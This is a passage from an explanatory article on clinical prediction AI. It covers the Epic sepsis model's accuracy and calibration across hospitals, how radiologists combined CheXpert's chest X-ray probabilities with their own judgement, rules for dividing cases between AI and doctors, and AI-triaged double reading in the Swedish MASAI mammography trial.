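Results elsewhere were similar. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

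### Why most alerts were false

When a condition is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than true ones. At the Michigan rates, 1,000 hospital stays would divide as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model flags 33% of the patients with sepsis, a share known as its sensitivity, and 17% of those without it. But there are 14 times as many patients without sepsis, so only 22 of the 181 alerts are correct. This share, 12%, is the alert's positive predictive value. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

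odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

The odds of sepsis before an alert are 66 to 934, or about 1 to 14. The ratio in brackets is 33/17, or 1.9, so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 7. If the model caught every case at the same false-alarm rate, only 29% of its alerts would be correct. If it still caught only a third of cases, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 17% to about 2% for half of its alerts to be correct.

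The predicted event is even rarer over a shorter time window. In Houston, 31% of patients with an alert had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about 8% developed it in the six hours after the alert.

A hospital that considers a missed case of sepsis 16 times as bad as a needless alert should accept up to 16 needless alerts for each correct one. The model produced seven, so the number of false alarms alone does not show that it was a bad model. Its worse failing was that an alert gave doctors little information. Of the Michigan patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis, compared with 5% of those without one, and two-thirds of all the cases were in patients without an alert.

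### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic objected that the Michigan test was hypothetical and ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The following year, Epic released a second version. It began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data first and changed its definition of when sepsis starts (Mohana, 2022, *Epic overhauls sepsis model amid scrutiny*). The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. An Epic spokesperson said doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose it (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version also replaced the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it.

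The revised model is much better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the revised model to local data. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the first version, which ran in the background on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a cutoff score for each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

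| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | High scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

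These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the revised model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the threshold there caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a common check for sepsis), the AUROC was still 0.80–0.90. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test.

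The study covered 198,494 visits in 2024, and clinicians did not see the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of patients. Of those flagged, 11% had sepsis. The number of flagged patients per sepsis case caught was therefore close to that of the first version at Michigan, but the model caught a far larger share of cases. Part of the improvement reflects an easier mix of patients, since 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department and hardly ever had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, and the best-balanced threshold caught 69% of cases while flagging 36% of patients.

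A model's measured performance also depends heavily on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model without local tuning on 31,951 stays at another Boston-area health system. They first gave each patient one score, as most studies do. For a patient with sepsis they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of the latest scores, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

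The second method is closer to a clinician's experience, because nobody knows during a stay which eight hours will matter. The first also ignores earlier false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. Still, 0.62 may be a low estimate for a tuned model. Dutta and colleagues also judged individual scores over eight hours and found 0.84. They used a tuned model, but they also pooled scores from different stages of the stay. Most sepsis starts soon after arrival, so pooling may raise a model's result simply because the model gives new arrivals higher scores.

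As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded to the meta-analysis by pointing out that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the second version, but it doesn't help patients in hospitals that still use the first.

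### Why probabilities stop fitting at another hospital

At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, even after local training. At every threshold, at most half of the patients selected had sepsis. The expected calibration error was 0.05, or five percentage points, which is large compared with the 2.9% of visits that involved sepsis.

One cause of poor calibration is a change in the patients. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 7.1% of patients have sepsis, and another hospital starts using it where the share is 2.2%. (These were the highest and lowest rates at the four health systems before exclusions.) If patients with sepsis look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, the odds shift in proportion to the base rates:

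new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A stated risk of 20%, or odds of 0.25, then corresponds to a true risk of only about 7% at the second hospital. In practice, patients also differ between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

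The mix of patients can change within weeks at a single hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations had left the hospitals with fewer but sicker patients, and total alerts rose by 43% despite the smaller number of patients. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

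Hospitals also record different things at different times. One may take blood counts from nearly everyone on arrival while another waits for a doctor's order, so a missing result means something different in each. Before training the revised model, staff at Mass General Brigham had to match each of its inputs to a local equivalent. They treated a blank entry for oxygen as meaning that the patient was breathing room air, a sensible guess in some hospitals that may be wrong in others. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that even within one hospital, common markers such as white blood cell counts did not separate patients with and without sepsis in some departments.

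The definition of the outcome matters just as much. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits. They found 5,832 cases using Sepsis-3, 3,881 using a definition for public health surveillance, and 2,366 using one based on federal quality reporting. A model whose probabilities added up to the Sepsis-3 total would therefore predict about two and a half times as many cases as the quality-reporting definition gives for the same visits.

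An alert can also change the outcome it predicts. If a correct alert leads to early antibiotics that prevent organ damage, it looks like a false alarm. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can look correct because it helped the patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this second effect may have inflated the revised model's accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the model's introduction.

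### Recalibration and retraining

Statisticians have several ways to correct probabilities using recent local cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling, the simplest that suits sepsis, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + b)), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

L is the logarithm of the odds. Changing b moves all the risks up or down, and changing a spreads them out or draws them together. In the two-hospital example, a = 1 and b = −1.22 turn the stated 20% into the correct 7%. The method needs relatively few cases because it estimates only two numbers. It fails if the error does not follow this kind of curve.

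Temperature scaling divides L by a single adjustable number, T. With a T of about 2.1, the overconfident rain forecaster's 1% and 99% become the correct 10% and 90%. The method is popular for systems that choose among many answers, where one T applies to all of them. It suits sepsis poorly because it can only move probabilities towards 50% or away from it, so it cannot lower both low and high risks when sepsis becomes rarer. A T of 2 would lower risks above 50%, but it would raise a 2% risk to 12.5%.

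Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the score rises. Suppose three groups of 100 patients have scores of 10, 20 and 30, and sepsis rates of 5%, 12% and 9%. The rate falls between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both a risk of 10.5%. Because it does not assume a particular curve, it needs many more cases than a method that does. With a 3% sepsis rate, 1,000 patients include only about 30 cases, and very few patients have high scores.

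None of these three methods can restore lost discrimination. They change the scores but never rank a patient with a lower score above one with a higher score, although isotonic regression may give both the same score. Even after perfect recalibration, the first version's flagged and unflagged groups at Michigan would still have had sepsis rates of 12% and 5%. Lowering the threshold would have caught more cases but also flagged many more patients.

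Retraining the model on local data can change how it ranks patients, because the model learns new weights or trees. Of the four methods, retraining needs the most data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits, and its staff had to prepare the inputs. Retraining cannot separate patients whose records look the same, or recover signs of illness that nobody wrote down. All four methods also depend on the local definition of sepsis. If a hospital recalibrates with billing codes, the model will give good estimates of the probability that a patient is billed for sepsis, which may differ from the probability that the patient has it.

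### Alert fatigue

Staff who see many false or redundant alerts tend to pay less attention to all of them, which is called alert fatigue. This complicates the choice of threshold, because the usual formula treats the harm of each needless alert as fixed. For example, if a threshold catches 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 80% of the alerts, 48% of cases get a response. If a lower threshold catches 80% of cases but the extra alarms reduce the response rate to 50%, only 40% of cases get a response.

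Less is known about how staff respond to Epic's alerts than about how many they get. The studies by Wong and colleagues and Ostermayer and colleagues did not measure how often clinicians overrode the alerts, and in the two Boston-area studies nobody saw them. The workload can still be large. At the four health systems, staff would have had to check 21–35 high scores to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. At five minutes per check, that would take about two to three hours per case.

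Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones for a patient after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours lowered the hour-by-hour AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts just when patients were about to develop sepsis.

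### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

Good predictions benefit patients only if someone acts on them in time. *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), reports evidence of this benefit from a programme in northwest London hospitals. The alert used live patient records to prompt earlier assessment, and researchers studied both patient outcomes and how clinicians responded. Flagged patients were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Their risk of dying in hospital fell by 14%, or about 14 fewer deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. The summary does not mention random assignment, so other changes in care may explain part of the difference, but the faster treatment suggests how the alert could have helped.

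The evidence for Epic's own model is weaker. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study that suggests it may improve outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. However, the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and an alert can lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, the death rate is 20%. If doctors also diagnose another 100 patients with milder sepsis, 2 of whom die, the rate falls to 11% even though the alert has saved nobody.

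A wider review, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced one. This makes it plausible that sepsis alerts save lives, but it does not show that Epic's model does. The large evaluations of the revised version measured how well it predicts sepsis, not whether it reduces deaths.

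## Radiologists given AI probabilities for chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to measure how doctors used an AI's predictions, which the large studies of the sepsis alert had not done. They showed professional radiologists the AI's probabilities for some patients' chest X-rays and withheld them for others. Radiology uses more AI than any other branch of medicine. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026. Most approved tools for clinical decisions assist a doctor rather than decide alone, so their results depend heavily on how doctors use them.

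### The experiment

The 227 radiologists assessed 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. In the four conditions, they saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It does not use the patient's clinical history, so a radiologist could have information that it lacked. For example, a cloudy patch often comes from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

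Radiologists used a slider to state the probability of each finding, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The two broad findings in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example patients with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test.

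Most of the radiologists (159) never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The results from these two smaller groups show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

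The researchers compared the answers with those of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, who assessed every patient using both the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, which could be wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that most chest conditions have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients they already suspect have the condition, so a study limited to tested patients would leave out many whose disease nobody noticed. They also argue that patients would benefit on average if diagnoses moved closer to the shared opinion of several experts. Their main results held when they excluded cases on which the panel was unsure, lowered the cutoff to 30%, or used the other radiologists in the experiment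 as the standard. These checks deal well with disagreement among experts, but they can't detect mistakes that radiologists share. If the AI picked up a sign of disease that specialists generally overlook, that would count as an AI error in the experiment.

### Better advice than most radiologists could give themselves

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. The best statistical combination of its predictions with a radiologist's reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

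When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their average performance did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history did help, bringing their probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's probability for a finding made radiologists more accurate when it was below 20% and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. Few patients had probabilities above 80%, so the effect of confident positive predictions is unclear. The AI also improved accuracy when radiologists were unsure on their own and reduced it when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

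One performance measure, the absolute difference between the radiologist's stated probability and the panel's yes or no, rewards exaggeration. It can therefore penalise a radiologist who sensibly becomes less sure after seeing an uncertain prediction. However, the share of wrong treatment decisions rose in the same middle range, so the scoring does not fully explain the harm.

Someone who used evidence perfectly could not be harmed in this way, because they would give an uninformative prediction no weight. On average, their decisions would be at least as good with the prediction as without it. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the two sources of evidence badly.

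### Automation neglect and signal dependence neglect

The number by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease is called the likelihood ratio of the evidence. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and one can then estimate how much weight a person gives each source:

log odds with AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

A perfect reasoner gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own (d = 1), and uses a likelihood ratio that includes only what the AI adds to their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 best fit the radiologists' answers. They call the lower weight on the AI's evidence automation neglect, a form of underreliance. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a disease at 20% and an AI adds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The probability should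 rise to 50%, but with b = 0.26 and d = 1 it rises only to 26%.

Automation neglect alone wastes information but does no harm, because the radiologist still adjusts their estimate in the right direction. The harm comes from signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence even though both draw on the same X-ray.

If 20% of patients have a disease, the odds that a given patient has it are 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. The AI's prediction also has a likelihood ratio of 3. If it rests on independent evidence, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. If the AI responded to the same shadow, the probability is still 43%. A radiologist who treats the two as independent arrives at 69% in both cases.

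The two errors can partly offset each other. With the estimated weights, this radiologist would end up at about 51%, which is too low if the AI's evidence is new and too high if it repeats what the radiologist already knew. So even one radiologist with fixed habits can trust the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

Neglecting dependence can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives the patient with the shadow a 30% chance of disease. Because that is above the usual 20%, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence goes from 43% to 56%. But suppose the AI usually gives a higher number when an X-ray has such a shadow, and among patients with the shadow, it gives one as low as 30% twice as often to those without the disease as to those with it. The prediction is then evidence against the disease, and the correct estimate is 27%.

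Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. AI predictions of 20–60% raised the radiologists' average probability, although the best combination of the evidence would have lowered it. The researchers sorted all assessments by what would happen if someone treated the AI as independent:

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in gap from the panel's verdict when radiologists saw the AI |
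|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The gap is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative change is an improvement. The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero, so the average barely changes.

This explanation is an inference, because nobody can observe a radiologist's reasoning directly. It assumes that the probabilities a radiologist gave without the AI capture all the evidence the radiologist and the AI share, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. Still, the alternatives they tried fit worse. Automation neglect alone cannot explain why uncertain predictions did harm. If fear of lawsuits led radiologists to report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, they would never lower an estimate, but they did when the AI was confident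 that a finding was absent.

These results are also averages, and about 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. People who generally give an AI too little weight can still accept some of its mistakes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports this among readers of breast scans.

### How typical the result is

Earlier experiments in other fields had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

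The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI. One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
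| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. Combining people with AI worked less well for choosing among fixed options than for creating something, such as a text or an image, although the average gain for creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference overall.

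The meta-analysis is now mainly a historical record, because AI has advanced a great deal since mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) presents an automated successor that adds new studies as they appear. If anything, the old finding has become more relevant to decisions, since the AI now outperforms the human more often.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how the value of AI assistance may change as AI improves. It assumes that people double-count any evidence they share with the AI. In the model, if this overlap is small, even a weak AI helps people. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. If it is large, the best arrangement switches directly from people alone to the AI alone as the AI improves, and assisting people is never best. In all three cases the AI alone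 eventually does best, unless people get better at using it. The losses that radiologists suffered with a 2019 classifier are therefore a poor guide to how large the losses would be with a current one.

### Deciding who takes which case

If radiologists combine evidence badly, one alternative is to delegate each case to either the AI or a radiologist. When only accuracy matters, the machine should defer to a person if

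P(person is right | x) > P(machine is right | x)

Here x is everything the system can observe about the case. If a calibrated AI puts a finding at 10%, its answer of "absent" has a 90% chance of being right. It should defer if radiologists are right about 95% of such cases and decide itself if they are right about 85%. Even an AI whose answer has only a 60% chance of being right should decide the case itself if radiologists are right 55% of the time.

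When some errors are worse than others and people's time is expensive, the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the radiologists treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies a decision threshold of one third. A reading cost about $10. If a missed finding costs $100, a reading is worth paying for only if it prevents the equivalent of at least one missed finding per ten patients. If a missed finding costs $10,000, preventing one per thousand is enough.

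For airspace opacity, the researchers then worked out the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI, using only the AI's probability to assign each case. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists take more cases, up to about 51%, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case, this division reduces harm from errors and saves about $4.90 per patient. Radiologists who combined evidence perfectly would work with the AI on far more cases. Even then, if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone because a radiologist's opinion would not change the decision.

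Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued more generally for separating the roles of AI and radiologists, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Hiding the AI's prediction may not suit every task, though. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with its prediction. Showing the prediction added a negligible benefit, however, and nearly all the gain came from choosing which cases to automate.

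The estimated division of X-ray cases between radiologists and AI treats one finding at a time. In a hospital, someone may still have to look at the same image for other reasons, in which case automating one finding saves little work. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only those that are difficult for the AI.

A good division of work also depends on whether the person's opinion could change the action taken. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) examined 500 chest X-rays read by five radiologists, focusing on the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most. If false alarms and missed findings are equally bad, the reader's opinion would have left the action unchanged in 11% of these cases. If false alarms are five times as bad as missed findings, acting requires a probability above 83%, and the reader's opinion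 would have changed nothing in 97% of them, even though the radiologists knew just as much. Sending people the cases where they disagree most with the model can therefore waste most of their time.

### Why calibration does not guarantee a good team

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a fixed rule for turning two calibrated predictors' probabilities into a yes or no can be less accurate than the worse predictor. Every such rule has some situation where this happens, unless it essentially always follows the same predictor. Following whichever predictor is more confident is therefore not always safe.

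A contrived example shows how this can happen. A radiologist and an AI each give 70 patients a probability of either 60% or 20%.

| Radiologist | AI | Patients | With the disease | Radiologist right | AI right | More confident one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
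| Total | | 70 | 22 | 52 | 52 | 42 |

The radiologist and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 20 patients to whom the radiologist gives 60%, 12 have the disease, and of the 50 who get 20%, 10 do. The same is true of the AI. When they disagree, 20% is the more confident answer, because it means being 80% sure that the disease is absent, but every patient they disagree on has the disease. Following the more confident answer gets 42 of the 70 patients right, while following either the radiologist or the AI alone gets 52. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 42 right.

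Calibration describes each predictor separately, so a 20% that is right on average can be far off among the patients to whom the other predictor gives 60%. The one exception is a calibrated prediction of 0% or 100%, which no further information can change. This exception allows a modest form of teamwork in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

Under the theorem, no rule is safe in every situation without more knowledge of how the radiologist and the AI behave together. This does not mean that teams usually fail. Anyone with records of past cases could see that disagreement between this radiologist and this AI means disease. Diagnosing disease when they disagree and no disease when they agree would get 68 of the 70 patients right. Teams can also succeed when the person and the AI make independent errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the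 most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which pooling the answers of people and AI systems beat either group alone because they made different kinds of mistakes. The answers were pooled after each had given a diagnosis, so nobody had to decide how much weight to give an AI's advice.

A delegation rule fitted to past cases relies on an estimate of how likely the person is to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this estimate must be calibrated on groups fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is. Suppose the AI is correct on about 80% of a group of cases and radiologists on about 85%. A rule that uses only these averages sends every case to radiologists. But if radiologists are correct on about 95% of one half and 75% of the other, while the AI is correct on about 80% of each, sending radiologists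 only the first half would raise overall accuracy from 85% to 87.5%.

The rule can do this only if it can distinguish the halves. If they differ in a clinical history that the system never receives, no amount of X-ray data will help. The radiologist is then worth consulting because they have that history, but without it the system can't determine when to consult them. Conversely, as a person's expertise depends more on fine details the system can observe, the delegating rule has to track those details too, until it may be able to use enough of them to replace the person.

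### Testing the remedies

There is little evidence that training improves how people use AI. The radiologists had already received instructions and 50 examples. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) review earlier work on training people to reason better about probabilities. They conclude that such training rarely helps unless it is extensive, and that its effects seldom carry over to other tasks. Attempts to stop people from double-counting shared evidence have had limited success.

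Telling people how often they were right may work better than instructions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Most of the experiments were not designed to let people learn. Those that told participants the correct outcomes had somewhat better results, and explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better teamwork only when people also got this feedback. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a promising hypothesis.

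People may need feedback on their own judgment as much as on the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overestimated their own judgment, and less because they distrusted the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a related pattern among the 227 radiologists, whose accuracy across 15 findings rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in calibration, which is as large as the average gain. The association weakened under some other measures of calibration, and it does not show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would produce the same gain.

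Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year, as they gained experience with it. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have checked it less carefully, and we can't tell which from the rate of agreement.

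Another remedy is to change the AI's advice rather than the person using it. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked 150 loan specialists to approve applicants who would repay on time and reject the others. Some saw an AI's estimate of the probability of repayment, some saw only whether it was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%, and some saw no AI output. According to the theory, the best cutoff was 50%. Specialists given that cutoff were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the probability, and 6 percentage points more accurate than those who saw no AI output.

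A specialist who gives their own doubts too much weight can make better decisions with less information. If they see that an applicant's score is 55%, they may reject the applicant. If they know only that the score is above 50%, they can't distinguish this applicant from one at 90% and are more likely to approve the loan, which is the better decision on average.

The specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked, so anything that led them to follow it more closely would have raised their accuracy. Radiologists do have useful information of their own, and to weigh a patient's history against the AI's prediction, they need to know whether that prediction is 51% or 99%. A cutoff also builds in a judgment about how serious each kind of error is, and these radiologists would need one near 33%, not 50%. If they are told only "above" or "below", they still can't tell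 whether the prediction adds anything to what they have already seen.

The X-ray results suggest showing the prediction only when it is very low, since that is where it helped radiologists. But in that range, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who had seen its prediction. Showing it selectively therefore makes most sense where the law or the hospital requires a person to decide every case. Radiologists would also soon learn that a missing prediction means the AI's prediction was uncertain, and nobody has tested how they would respond to that.

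## Breast cancer screening: a risk score decides how many people read a scan

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment assessed every case, however confident the AI was. Some breast screening programmes now use an AI's estimate of risk to decide how many radiologists read each scan. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). Doubtful scans go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Many countries have too few radiologists, and those they have spend most of their screening time confirming that normal scans are normal, because screening finds cancer in only about 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women.

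### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases in which it is confident enough and withholds its output in the rest. The idea is old: Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, cite work on a "reject option" from 1970. Let n be the number of cases, λ the lowest confidence at which the system may decide, and n(λ) the number of cases at or above that level. Then

coverage = n(λ) / n

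error rate among automated cases = (wrong answers among those n(λ) cases) / n(λ)

Suppose a calibrated system is 99% confident in 600 of 1,000 cases, 90% confident in 300 and 60% confident in 100. Raising the threshold lowers both coverage and the error rate.

| Lowest confidence for automation | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate among automated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 76 | 7.6% |
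| 90% | 90% | 36 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

These error rates are predictable only because the system is calibrated. An overconfident system makes more errors than its confidence implies, and an underconfident one sends people cases it could have handled. Someone setting the threshold from past cases should also allow for chance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* describes a cautious method that uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate instead of the observed rate. If a system made no errors in 300 past cases above the threshold, its true error rate could still be about 1%.

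A single error rate is not enough to judge a screening system. A system that called every scan normal would be wrong for only about 6 women in 1,000, but it would miss every cancer. Programmes therefore need to know separately how many of the women the AI rates as low-risk have cancer and how many of the women it flags are healthy.

### Sweden: one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10, so the AI never cleared a scan by itself.

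The score is a ranking, not a probability. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, explains that the scale is designed to give each score to about a tenth of scans. Their interim report on the trial shows how well the score separated the women in the AI group.

| AI score | Scans | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 scans |
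|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

Scans with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers found, so a second reader is worth far more for some scans than for others. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or roughly a tenth more. If that proportion held at every score, second readers would find one extra cancer for about every 150 scans that scored 10, but only one for about every 50,000 that scored 1 to 7. The true difference may be smaller, because cancers in low-scoring scans may be harder to see and a single reader may have missed some.

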